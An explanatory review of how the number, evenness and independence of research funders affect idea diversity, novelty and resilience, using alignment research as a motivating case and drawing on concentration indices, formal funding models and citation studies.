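# Funder diversity, idea diversity and resilience in research fields, with alignment research as the case

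## What funder diversity is and how to measure it

Funder diversity is the degree to which a research field draws its money from many sources that give similar amounts and that decide and fail independently. The usual argument for it is that depending on a single source is risky. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found versions of that argument in energy policy, finance, ecology and research strategy: a mix of options should foster resilience, promote innovation and guard against groupthink. Whether the argument holds for research funders is an empirical question. The answer matters somewhat in practice for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as intended), a young field that relies on a few philanthropic sources and lost one of them, the FTX Future Fund, in November 2022.

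### Who pays for research, and why it matters

Academic researchers get funding in several ways. Governments give universities core funding, also known as block grants, to spend on research in general. Government agencies and research councils run competitions in which researchers submit proposals, usually scored by other researchers. Charities and philanthropic foundations also make grants, and companies pay for work that interests them, often by contract. Thelwall, Simrick and colleagues (2023) suggest in *What is research funding, how does it influence research* that analysts sometimes separate philanthropists who answer to no donors from ordinary charities, because their motives may differ.

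American universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026, *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024*). The federal government supplied 55% of it and the universities' own funds about 26%. Nonprofit organisations, businesses, and state and local governments each supplied between 5% and 6%. The mix varies a lot by field. The federal government funded 80% of the spending in atmospheric science, while universities funded 54% of the spending in anthropology.

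Researchers depend on funders to different degrees. A professor with a permanent salary whose research needs only a library can ignore them. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) points out that winning a grant can decide whether a researcher keeps a "soft-money" post, where the salary comes wholly or partly from external grants. Thelwall and colleagues describe four levels of funder influence on a project's goals, from weakest to strongest. The researcher relabels existing goals to match the call, modifies them, or develops new ones for the funder, and at the strongest level the funder specifies the project, as when a drug company contracts for a vaccine trial. They expect funders to have the most influence where research needs expensive resources, but they did not measure this.

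Some evidence suggests that where a research group gets its money is associated with where it gets its ideas. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites a study of German science and engineering groups in 2000. Groups with a large share of their funding from big companies started from ideas that might benefit those companies, while groups funded mainly by public money took their ideas from within science. Groups that already liked commercial problems may, however, have sought company money. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* reports that Danish biomedical scientists perceived considerable pressure to adapt their work as resources concentrated on specialties that private funders favoured.

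Funders also shape a field by what they turn down. *Integration vs segregation* (2024) cites studies in which grant reviewers penalised highly novel and highly interdisciplinary proposals. If every funder reviews proposals in the same way, an idea that one funder rejects will probably fail everywhere. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that if competition for grants homogenises viewpoints, the research community becomes more prone to blind spots and confirmation bias. Much of the case for funder diversity depends on whether competition does homogenise viewpoints.

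### Number, evenness and independence

Stirling breaks diversity into variety (how many types of thing there are), balance (how much there is of each) and disparity (how different the types are). He argues that diversity requires all three. For funders, these correspond to how many there are, how evenly funding is split among them, and how independent they are of one another.

His electricity example shows why counting the options is not enough. A system that runs on equal parts of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one that runs on equal parts of coal, nuclear and renewables, even though it has four sources rather than three. Evenness also matters. A portfolio that takes 90% of its energy from one of three very different resources might reasonably count as less diverse than one split equally among three more similar resources.

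Independence is the degree to which funders differ in source of wealth, advisers, criteria and judgement, so that one funder's decision or failure does not predict another's. It is the hardest of these properties to observe, partly because funders can be independent in one respect and not in another. American federal agencies have their own missions and choose their own projects, but Congress and the White House shape all of their budgets, so the same election can affect a physicist and a biologist whose grants come from different agencies. Knott (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that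 the National Science Foundation had also awarded significantly fewer grants than usual nine days before that fiscal year ended.

In Denmark, by contrast, funders have separate money but similar judgement. Madsen and Aagaard's *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (2020) examined nearly 20,000 competitive grants from fifteen major public and private funders. The money converged on a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. They suggest that overlapping priorities, criteria dominated by "excellence" and a lack of coordination all contributed. In a thesis on almost 120,000 grants from 22 Danish and British funders, Madsen concluded that similar priorities and criteria led to more concentration than any single funder might have intended. The Danish study shows that funding can be concentrated even with fifteen funders, but it had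 no comparison country with fewer funders, so it cannot show whether fewer would have concentrated it more.

### Who gives and who receives

The Danish finding is about recipients, and here the literature invites confusion. Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funders. Recipient concentration is the share that goes to its best-funded researchers. Papers on the "concentration" of research funding are often about recipients only, including the 92 that Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*

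*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) gives figures for both funder concentration and recipient concentration in Québec. Six research councils, three provincial and three national, supplied 70.5% of the province's external research funding. Among researchers with grants from the national social science council, 10% held 80% of the council's funds. The same share of researchers held 57% of the funds from the natural science and engineering council and 50% of those from the health council.

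Funding can be concentrated among recipients without being concentrated among funders, and vice versa. In Denmark, fifteen funders gave out close to 53 billion kroner between 2004 and 2016, and 20% of the country's researchers received almost 90% of it, a researcher on the study wrote in Research Professional News. If a field's only funder divided its budget equally among everyone in the field, funder concentration would be as high as possible, but there would be no recipient concentration. So evidence that very large grants bring diminishing returns is a reason to spread money over more people, which one funder could do alone.

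### What diversity might improve

People who argue for more funders have several different benefits in mind.

Idea diversity is how many distinct topics, methods and hypotheses a field pursues, and how evenly it spreads its effort over them. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* measures it in publications by the variety, evenness and disparity of their topics, as in Stirling's scheme. Novelty is how unusual a single piece of work is compared with earlier work. Researchers usually measure it by looking for rare combinations of references or terms. Uptake is how widely later researchers use the work, and the usual measure is citations.

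A finding is robust if it holds when other teams or methods test it. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), an essay on the resilience of science, cites a large replication project in psychology that reproduced only 36 of 97 published results by the criterion of statistical significance. The essay uses a definition of resilience from ecology, the capacity to absorb disturbance and still retain essential function and identity. For a field that loses a funder, this means keeping its people, projects and range of ideas.

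A field can do well on some of these outcomes and badly on others. Suppose two fields have 100 researchers each. In field A, one foundation pays everybody, and everybody uses the same method. They cite each other constantly and several labs repeat every important experiment, so uptake is high and the findings that survive are robust. But the field has only one idea, and if the foundation closes, all 100 researchers lose their jobs. In field B, ten foundations each pay ten researchers to work on a different method. The field has ten ideas, and if one foundation closes, only ten people lose their jobs. But each group is too small to repeat its own experiments, and few people outside the group cite its work. If all ten foundations' founders held their wealth in shares of the same company, field B's ideas would be just as varied, but it would no longer be resilient, because a crash in those shares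 could end funding for all ten groups at once.

Measurements also diverge in practice. Sobkowicz contrasts the steady growth in the number of papers with an estimate that their average disruptiveness (how far a paper turns later work in a new direction) fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, though some researchers dispute the index behind that estimate.

Resilience depends on the type of shock. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Declines in research funding and science ecosystem fragility*, modelled cancer research as a network of collaborations among 233 countries and territories. Removing the United States reduced the network's efficiency, a measure of how easily information travels through it, by more than half, whereas removing China or Germany reduced it by less than 10%. After a 40% cut in American activity, the European Union would have had to increase its own activity by 123%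 to make up the loss. However, the existing network withstood the random loss of links better than shuffled versions of itself, possibly because of its American hub. A dominant source may therefore protect a field against many small losses but leave it exposed to one large one. The model covers countries and collaborations, so it is only an analogy for funders, though a useful one.

### The Herfindahl index

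The Herfindahl index, H, measures funder concentration as the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the field's spending. It is 1 for a single funder and 0.1 for ten equal funders. *Measures of Concentration* describes its use by O. C. Herfindahl in a study of the steel industry, and competition authorities still apply it to markets. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. With the shares written as fractions, H is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. The department uses percentages, so its answer is 2,600 on a scale that runs to 10,000.

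H is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from the field's budget came from the same funder. Its reciprocal, 1/H, is the effective number of funders, which is how many equal-sized funders would produce the same concentration. In *The Anatomy of Concentration*, Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024) give the example of a market of six firms with shares ranging from 49% to 1.6%, where the effective number of firms is three.

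They also show that H is one of many possible measures. Their general measure has a parameter, q, that sets how much weight large shares get. At q = 0 it is a head count, at q = 1 it gives number and evenness equal weight, and at q = 2 it is 1/H. The choice of q can change the conclusion. In the average American industry, 1/H for employment fell by 40% between 1990 and 2013, which looks like rising concentration, but at q = 1 the effective number of firms rose by 6.7% between 1990 and 2020.

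Before calculating H, we must also decide what counts as one funder. If each category of source in the American university figures counts as a single funder, H is about 0.38 and the effective number of funders is 2.6. This is crude, since "institution funds" come from hundreds of universities. If the federal government is instead split into its six largest funding agencies plus a remainder, the effective number rises to 5.5. Which figure is right depends on how independent the agencies are, which H does not measure.

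### Funding risk

A small extension brings independence in. Suppose that each funder's budget changes from year to year by a random percentage with variance σ², and that the changes in any two funders' budgets have correlation ρ. The change in the field's total budget is the average of the funders' changes, weighted by their shares. Its variance has two parts:

- Each funder adds its own variance times the square of its share. Over all funders this comes to σ²H.
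- Each pair of different funders adds their covariance, ρσ², times the product of their shares, counted once in each order. The shares sum to 1, so all the squares and products together also sum to 1. The squares take up H of that, which leaves 1 − H for the products, and this part comes to σ²ρ(1 − H).

So the variance of the field's budget is

σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)]

and the number of equal, independent funders that would carry the same risk is 1/[H + ρ(1 − H)]. The choice of H over its rivals is no longer arbitrary here, because the squared shares come straight out of the variance.

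Ten equal funders give H = 0.1. If they are independent, the bracket is 0.1 and they count as ten. If ρ = 0.5, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and they count as about 1.8. If a single funder's budget typically swings by 20% a year, the field's total funding typically swings by 6.3% when the ten funders are independent and by 14.8% when their correlation is 0.5.

| Equal funders | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
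|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

However many funders join, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5. Two independent funders are therefore slightly safer than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. In the field with ten funders and ρ = 0.5, adding ten more of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.8 to 1.9, while halving the correlation raises it to 3.1. A long list of funders can therefore mislead when many of them depend on the same source of wealth or the same circle of advisers.

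Similar reasoning applies to funders' judgements. If each of ten funders has a one in ten chance of backing an unusual idea, and they decide independently, the idea has a 65% chance of finding at least one backer. If all ten follow the same panel's advice, the chance is only 10%. The correlation between funders' judgements is separate from the correlation between their budgets, and one could be high while the other is low.

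The formula assumes that every funder is equally volatile, which is doubtful when one is a government agency and another is a fortune held in one company's shares. Variance also rises with windfalls, so using it to measure risk treats unexpected gains as a danger. Correlations from calm years may understate how much funders' giving falls together in a crisis. Stirling calls the assumptions needed to measure difference from past price movements "sometimes heroic".

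Independence also has drawbacks. Stirling notes that deliberate diversification means backing options that would otherwise rank lower, and tends to add transaction costs and sacrifice economies of scale. Thelwall and colleagues conjecture that one adequate source of money may be more efficient for a single project than several that need coordinating, but also that researchers with several funders may depend less on each and so be freer to innovate.

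### The experiment nobody has run

In an ideal test of funder diversity, experimenters would take many comparable fields, fix each field's total budget, and randomly assign how many funders supply it. They would also randomly assign whether those funders share advisers and sources of wealth. After about a decade, they would compare the fields' topics, novelty, citations and replication rates, then withdraw one funder from each field and see which researchers were still working two years later.

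Nobody has run this experiment, and it is hard to see who could, since nobody controls that many funders. Even the effect of a single grant is hard to measure. Thelwall and colleagues write that it is usually impossible to establish what would have happened without a given grant, because researchers have so many other sources of funding, and a group that loses one competition may win another. Even with a good control group, it is hard to tell whether the money improved the projects or the reviewers picked better ones. Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues (2021) add in *Getting to the Bottom of Research Funding* that researchers have often studied funding too simply. Comparing whole fields is also difficult, because funders are drawn to fields that already look promising. A field may have many funders because it has many good ideas, and a simple correlation would look the same if having many funders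 had produced those ideas.

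## Formal models of several funders choosing projects

Modellers can vary the number of funders while holding everything else fixed, but few have done exactly that. Most have asked who should be able to approve a project, how a single funder should choose among proposals, or how researchers should share results. Each of these bears on part of the question of how funder diversity affects a research field.

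### When one approval is enough

Every funder turns down some good projects and pays for some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) studies how these mistakes add up under different decision-making arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower office and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, several decision-makers can each approve projects on their own, so a project that one rejects can go to another. Sah and Stiglitz had markets and bureaucracies in mind, but a field with several independent funders is also a polyarchy.

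Suppose each funder would approve a given project with probability p. If n funders decide independently, they all reject it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses this formula for a polyarchy of any size.

If each funder independently has a probability p = 0.2 of funding a good but unusual idea, the chance that at least one of five funders will fund it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Having five funders also raises the chance for a bad idea with p = 0.05, to 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

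| Funders | Good idea, independent funders | Bad idea, independent funders | Good idea, funders who share one opinion half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In the last column, the good idea's chance of being funded never exceeds 0.6, however many funders there are. Sah and Stiglitz assume that decision-makers judge independently, and the gain from having more funders disappears if those decision-makers always agree.

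More funders also change the mix of projects. Suppose researchers propose 100 good ideas and 900 bad ones. One funder backs 20 good ideas and 45 bad ones. Five funders together back 67 good and 204 bad, so the share of good projects falls from 31% to 25%. Having five funders is better only if a good project gains more than about 3.4 times what a bad one loses. That seems plausible for research, where a failure usually costs one grant and a success can be useful for decades.

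The comparison favors the five funders, though, because they pay for 271 projects and the single funder pays for 65. Suppose the total budget is fixed, so all five must raise their standards until they back only 65 projects between them. If each judges a project's quality with a normally distributed error, they would then back about 26 good ideas and 39 bad ones. Five funders still do better than one, but a good idea's chance of funding rises only from 0.20 to 0.26, so most of the earlier rise to 0.67 came from the extra money.

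The remaining gain comes from having five separate assessments of each idea, which a single funder could also buy. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if assessments cost almost nothing, a committee cannot do worse than a polyarchy, because it can adopt the rule that one member's approval is enough. Regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to several people who each make grants on their own judgement, comes close to this rule.

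In practice, assessments cost something. If each idea goes from funder to funder until one accepts it or all five refuse, a good idea needs 3.4 assessments on average and a bad one needs 4.5, and each assessment may require a new proposal. In the 1988 model, the best number of decision-makers rises when assessments get cheaper or the pool of projects gets better.

Polyarchy does not always do better than hierarchy. With two decision-makers, the arrangements differ only when the two disagree, in which case a polyarchy funds the project and a hierarchy rejects it. If good and bad projects are equally common, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, polyarchy does better when each decision-maker is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. In the example above, a funder rejects 80% of good ideas and accepts 5% of bad ones, so polyarchy would do better.

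That result takes the approval rates as given. Sah and Stiglitz show that a funder in a polyarchy should set a higher bar than an office in a hierarchy would, because some of the proposals it receives have already been rejected elsewhere. With fixed approval rates, a worse pool of projects favours hierarchy, but in their worked example with adjusted standards, polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good.

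Who makes the decisions also matters more when fewer people make them. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. By analogy, a field with one funder might have both better and worse periods than a field with many.

### Projects that could do harm

When a project could hurt people who had no say in it, a second chance at funding is dangerous. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all want the common good and can each take an initiative that affects everyone else. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than is optimal, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

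If each of five well-meaning funders has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, and any one of them can fund it alone, the project has a 23% chance of going ahead. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) gives the example of a dangerous technology that four out of five people decide not to release, but that the fifth can release anyway.

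Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, a funder that wants to back a project that all the others have refused has some reason to doubt its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position would defer to the group.

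Freitas-Groff replies that people may already conform more than they would if they reasoned alone. If so, instinct might already correct for the curse, and a deliberate rule would overcorrect. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Neither reply measures how much funders conform. The fifteen Danish funders whose money converged on similar topics may have conformed too much, but they were choosing ordinary research, where the curse matters less.

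A rule between letting any funder act alone and requiring them all to agree is to require approval from two of the five. The dangerous project's chance of being funded then falls from 23% to 2%, and the good unusual idea's chance falls from 67% to 26%. Both figures are better than with a single funder, who would approve them 5% and 20% of the time. The funders would have to form their opinions separately before comparing them, because a second opinion copied from the first adds no information. Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when the pool of projects is worse.

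### Searching a landscape

Finishing a project changes which projects are worth doing next. Epistemic landscape models include this effect, while the approval formula treats each project in isolation. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, traces these models to one published by Weisberg and Muldoon in 2009. The landscape represents a research topic. Each point is a possible project, with its own question, methods and instruments, and similar projects are close together. The height of a point is how significant the project's result would be, which researchers learn only by exploring.

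Weisberg and Muldoon modelled researchers with different strategies. "Followers" moved towards the best ground that others had already explored, while "mavericks" looked for unexplored ground. Groups made up only of followers did much worse than researchers who ignored one another, and groups that included mavericks did better. Critics later found problems in the model and its code. Sakamoto adds that researchers' strategies are hard to control, so studying funding may be more useful.

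Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added one central funder to the landscape. His simulation works as follows:

1. The computer starts with a flat map and adds hills of random height and width in random places.
2. Researchers start at random points, with grants lasting two to seven years.
3. When a grant ends, the height of that point counts towards the field's total, and the researcher applies to move to the highest neighbouring point.
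4. These researchers compete with newcomers, who apply from random points. The funder accepts about one applicant in five, and the others leave the field.
5. Finished projects change the map. A completed point drops to zero. A major discovery also lowers the ground around it and creates a new hill somewhere else.

Avin ran this model for 50 simulated years under five selection rules. An all-knowing funder picks the highest points on the map. A funder using a version of peer review picks the highest points it can see, which lie within about two steps of a past or present project. A lottery picks at random. An "old boys" rule renews everyone's grant and admits nobody new. "Triage" assigns half of the grants by the peer-review rule and the other half by lottery among projects that reviewers cannot see.

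On large maps, of 100 by 100 points or more, the lottery produced more significant results than peer review. With all the changes in step 5 included, the lottery and triage did about as well as the all-knowing funder. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which presents an earlier version of the model, also included a small map of 50 by 50 points, where the lottery did slightly worse than peer review because it ignored useful information about past successes. Avin thinks large maps are more realistic for funders, since a topic as broad as new cancer therapies probably offers more than 10,000 distinct projects.

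Peer review does worse than a lottery on large maps because reviewers keep funding projects on hills that somebody has already found. Each finished project lowers its hill, while new hills appear where the reviewers can't see them. A lottery wastes many grants on low ground, but some of the newcomers it funds start near undiscovered hills.

Peer review outperforms the lottery if reviewers can see far enough, although triage still outperforms peer review at ranges of four or five steps. Avin bases his two-step range on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, which found that review scores dropped sharply when more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

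It depends even more on where newcomers start. In Avin's model, anyone who fails to win a grant leaves, and a replacement arrives at a random point on the map. Sakamoto objects that most new researchers train in existing laboratories and start near their supervisors' projects. In his own model of 20 researchers, some of the money goes to the most successful, and the rest goes either to five lottery winners or equally to everyone, like a block grant.

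When all newcomers came from other fields, as Avin in effect assumes, the lottery and equal shares did about equally well. When they all came from inside the field, equal shares did clearly better except in the very short run. A small steady income kept researchers in unpopular areas working long enough to find something, whereas many of them left under the lottery. Equal shares kept a clear advantage when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside, and above that the lottery was slightly ahead.

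Both models vary the rule for choosing projects but not the number of funders. They still suggest that the number of funders matters less than whether they choose differently from one another. Ten funders using the same kind of peer review would all see the same part of Avin's map, so splitting one funder into ten would probably change little, whereas adding a funder with a different rule could change a lot. Triage is in effect two funders with equal budgets, one using peer review and the other a lottery.

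The Health Research Council of New Zealand started using lotteries in 2013, and several other funders followed. One argument for lotteries is that peer review is already somewhat random. Sakamoto cites a study that resampled reviewers' scores from an Australian funder to create 1,000 hypothetical panels. Of the 620 proposals that the funder had supported, only 255 won funding from all 1,000. In principle, a lottery also needs less detailed proposals, but another study found that applicants spent as long on their proposals as before.

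Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, write that most proposed lotteries first screen out weak applications. They cite a warning that this screening may preserve existing funding gaps between Black and white applicants.

### Slower sharing and useful disagreement

In Avin's model, researchers share results only when a grant ends and never talk to each other directly. Zollman's models, from 2007 and 2010, are about direct communication between researchers. As Wu and O'Connor describe them, researchers choose between two or more options, such as two treatments for the same disease, and each option succeeds at a fixed rate that nobody knows. In every round, each researcher tests the option that looks best to them, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

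A run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option. Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and the other 45%. In a trial with 100 patients on each, the worse treatment will come out ahead roughly one time in five. If everybody sees that trial and switches, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. When fewer researchers are connected, some do not hear about the misleading result and keep testing the better treatment. Zollman found that less connected communities reached the right answer more often, but took longer.

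His historical example is stomach ulcers. An influential but flawed study in 1954 convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most of them settled on acid as the cause. Warren and Marshall overturned this view only in the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking for bacteria.

Rosenstock and colleagues showed that slower sharing helps mainly on hard problems, where the options are close in quality and the data are noisy. On easy problems almost every community succeeds, so slower sharing just causes delay. Even on hard problems, it works by keeping useful data from people who need it. Wu and O'Connor conclude that there are better ways to preserve disagreement. Replication data are needed to tell whether independent teams produce more reliable findings in practice.

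Zollman's model has no funders, but funders could preserve disagreement without restricting communication by paying some researchers to keep testing the less popular option. Researchers have too little incentive to test it on their own, because they would bear the whole burden of producing information that benefits everyone.

This is partly an argument for fewer funders. Wu and O'Connor suggest that when one or a few sources supply most of a field's money, they can set some aside for less promising theories. This is harder with many funders unless they coordinate, because each can leave the unpopular theories to someone else. But a dominant funder has to want to do this and know which theories the field is neglecting. If several funders disagree about which theory is best, they will support different ones without planning to.

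### A funder with an interest in the answer

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, adapted Zollman's model to a funder that wants a particular result. They start with drugs that many doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats and so prevent heart attacks. Some cardiologists judged the drugs by whether they made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks to measure, while a group around Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and it became standard. A large trial later found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

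The companies funded researchers who already favoured the quicker measure, and the money made those researchers more productive and influential, so the companies did not need to corrupt anyone.

In the model, 20 researchers compare two options with true success rates of 50% and 45%. Each researcher's method has its own bias, which can make either option look better or worse than it is. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. A company that sells the worse option funds anyone whose method makes that option look more than a few percentage points better than it is. The money pays for extra trials and does not change anyone's beliefs or methods.

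Even small amounts of company money made the community less likely to settle on the better option. The funded researchers produced more of the evidence and trained more of the newcomers, so their methods spread. When everyone used the same method, the company could not select researchers by method, so its money had no effect.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder, which is the closest any of these models comes to varying the number of funders. When the public funder supported the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because company money had helped make them productive. When it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity, the community did much better. The public funder had its own money in both cases, but its judgement was independent of the company's only in the second. A real funder would need accurate records of who had paid for which work to follow this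 second policy.

The company in this model knows the bias of every researcher's method from the start, which is unrealistic. In a 2023 extension, it has to learn by trial and error which of 100 researchers tend to produce results it likes. It could still shift the consensus, and this was easier when the researchers' methods varied more. With enough variety, it could push the community to the opposite of the right answer. When a second funder chose researchers at random, the company needed more variety to succeed. The company could fund as many researchers as it liked in every round, which probably exaggerates its power.

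Diversity means different things in the two models, so this result doesn't show that idea diversity is bad for a field. In Avin's model it means working on different projects, many of which can be worth doing, while in Holman and Bruner's it means measuring the same thing in different ways when only one answer is right. More variety in their model therefore also means more methods that mislead. Even with no company involved, greater variety made the modeled community less likely to settle on the better option.

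## Studies of papers and teams with more than one funder

To count the funders behind real research, most researchers start with the acknowledgements in published papers, where authors name who paid for the work. They then check whether papers with more funders, or more kinds of funder, get more citations or come from more interdisciplinary teams.

### Funding acknowledgements as data

Web of Science, a commercial index of papers and their citations, has recorded acknowledgements systematically since August 2008. In *The Impact of Research Funding on Scientific Outputs*, Gök, Rigby and Shapira (2014) found acknowledgements in 67% of the science papers published in 2013. Among the five countries that published the most, the share ranged from 63% in Japan to 86% in China.

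The index stores funders' names as the authors wrote them, so one agency can appear under dozens of spellings. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026), Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai tried to match 7.4 million distinct names to known organisations and found at least one match for 1.9 million, which covered 72% of all mentions. When they checked 250 papers by hand, their data contained 73% of the funders named and a complete list for only 54% of the papers. Almost every name that occurred at least 1,000 times had a match, while about three quarters of the rarest names had none. Some of the rare names are probably misspellings of large agencies, but others are presumably small funders. If so, the count is least accurate in fields with many small funders.

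Even a complete list of the funders named in acknowledgements would leave out a lot. Acknowledgements rarely state amounts, so a travel grant counts as much as a five-year programme. Authors seldom mention core funding from their own university, and Gök and colleagues think it paid for many of the papers that list no funder. Aagaard and colleagues add that some researchers conceal funders, for example because several have paid for nearly the same project or because a company wants secrecy. Others name a prestigious funder that had little to do with the paper.

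The number of funders on a paper also doesn't show how many funders its field has. Suppose ten equal funders each pay for a tenth of a field's papers and never share one. Every paper has a single funder, but the field's effective number of funders is ten. If two funders jointly and equally pay for every paper in another field, each paper has two funders, and so does the field. Studies of papers can therefore test only the claim that a project gains from having several backers, which is one part of the case for funder diversity. Dalsgaard and colleagues suggest using their dataset to compare how concentrated funders are in different fields. That would come closer to measuring a field's funder diversity, though it would count papers rather than money.

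### Citations in six small countries

Gök and colleagues analysed 242,406 papers that researchers in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland published between 2009 and 2011. They sorted funders into four categories: the country's own public funders, other countries' public funders, the European Union, and private funders, including companies and charities. They also gave each paper two scores. "Funding intensity" is the number of funders divided by the number of authors. "Funding variety" is supposed to capture how many of the funders differ from one another.

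They downloaded citation counts in 2012 and ran a separate regression for each country. More than a third of the papers had no citations yet, which is more than standard models for counts can easily handle, so they used a two-part model. It estimates the probability that a paper belongs to a group that will never be cited, and how many citations the remaining papers receive. The model adjusts for subject, number of authors, the continents where co-authors work and the time since publication.

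The table gives the estimated difference in citations for each kind of funder a paper may have and for a 1-point rise in each score, with everything else in the model held equal.

| Country | Own public funder | Foreign public funder | EU | Private funder | Variety score | Funders per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +13% | +18% | +14% | +49% | +21% | −6% |
| Denmark | +14% | +17% | +22% | +30% | +17% | −10% |
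| Netherlands | +20% | +19% | +14% | +32% | +23% | −3% |
| Norway | +15% | +22% | +16% | +26% | +7% | −3% |
| Sweden | +14% | +23% | +21% | +29% | +14% | −3% |
| Switzerland | +29% | +28% | +29% | +31% | +14% | −7% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In at least five of the six countries, papers with higher variety scores were also more likely to be among the most cited, but funding made little difference to whether a paper was never cited. The six samples overlap, because a paper with Danish and Swedish authors counts in both countries, so the six results are not independent.

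Gök and colleagues suggest that additional funders bring experience and resources. If they are right, the variety result would directly support giving projects several backers, though this depends on what the variety score measures.

### What the variety score measures

The accepted preprint defines the score in two ways. The text gives it as the number of funders divided by the number of unique funders, but the list of variables gives the inverse. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the first ratio can never be less than 1, so the regression presumably used the second.

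Under the second definition, a paper that lists two grants from the Danish research council and one from the EU scores 2/3. A paper with five different funders scores 1, as does a paper with only one, and a paper with none scores 0. The score therefore does not distinguish one funder from five and mostly separates funded papers from unfunded ones.

The spread of the scores fits this reading. For a score between 0 and 1 with mean m, the largest possible variance is m(1 − m), which occurs when every paper scores exactly 0 or 1. The Danish papers have a mean of 0.57, so the limit is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. Their standard deviation is 0.47, which gives a variance of 0.221, or 90% of the limit. The variances for the other five countries are between about 85% and 92% of their limits.

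Gök and colleagues also concluded that variety has no significant diminishing returns, because adding the square of the score did not improve the model. But most papers scored 0 or 1, which are their own squares, so this test had almost no chance of finding diminishing returns.

The funder categories are more informative. Take a Danish paper with five authors and one national public funder. If a second national funder joins, the variety score stays at 1 and the number of funders per author rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the model predicts about 2% fewer citations. If the second funder is the EU instead, the model predicts about 19% more. (This assumes that the regression used the plain ratio of funders to authors. Gök and colleagues write that they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, but its standard deviation in Norway is 1.92, which is impossible on that scale.)

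In this model, a second funder of the same kind makes almost no difference to citations, while a funder of a new kind goes with noticeably more of them. This roughly fits Avin's simulations, which suggest that extra funders help only when they differ from the existing ones. The support is weak because the model multiplies the effects of the categories together. This treats each new kind of funder as adding its full percentage, without testing whether combinations do better or worse than that.

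### Foreign co-funders

Wang and Shapira published a similar analysis of nanotechnology papers in 2015. As Hladchenko and Costas (2025) summarize it in *Funding, authorship patterns and citation impact of articles funded by Ukrainian agencies*, sponsored papers appeared in higher-ranking journals and received more citations than unsponsored ones. Papers with funding from several countries also did better on both measures. Wang and Shapira thought work with several funders might go through more rigorous review, but they also noted that funding agencies might simply pick the best projects.

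Hladchenko and Costas's own results for Ukraine are less consistent. They studied papers from 2020 to 2023 that acknowledged one of three Ukrainian agencies. Among papers funded by the National Academy of Sciences, those with a foreign co-funder consistently had more citations, while those without one had no more than unfunded papers. But among papers from 2022 and 2023 funded by the education ministry, those without a foreign co-funder had more citations.

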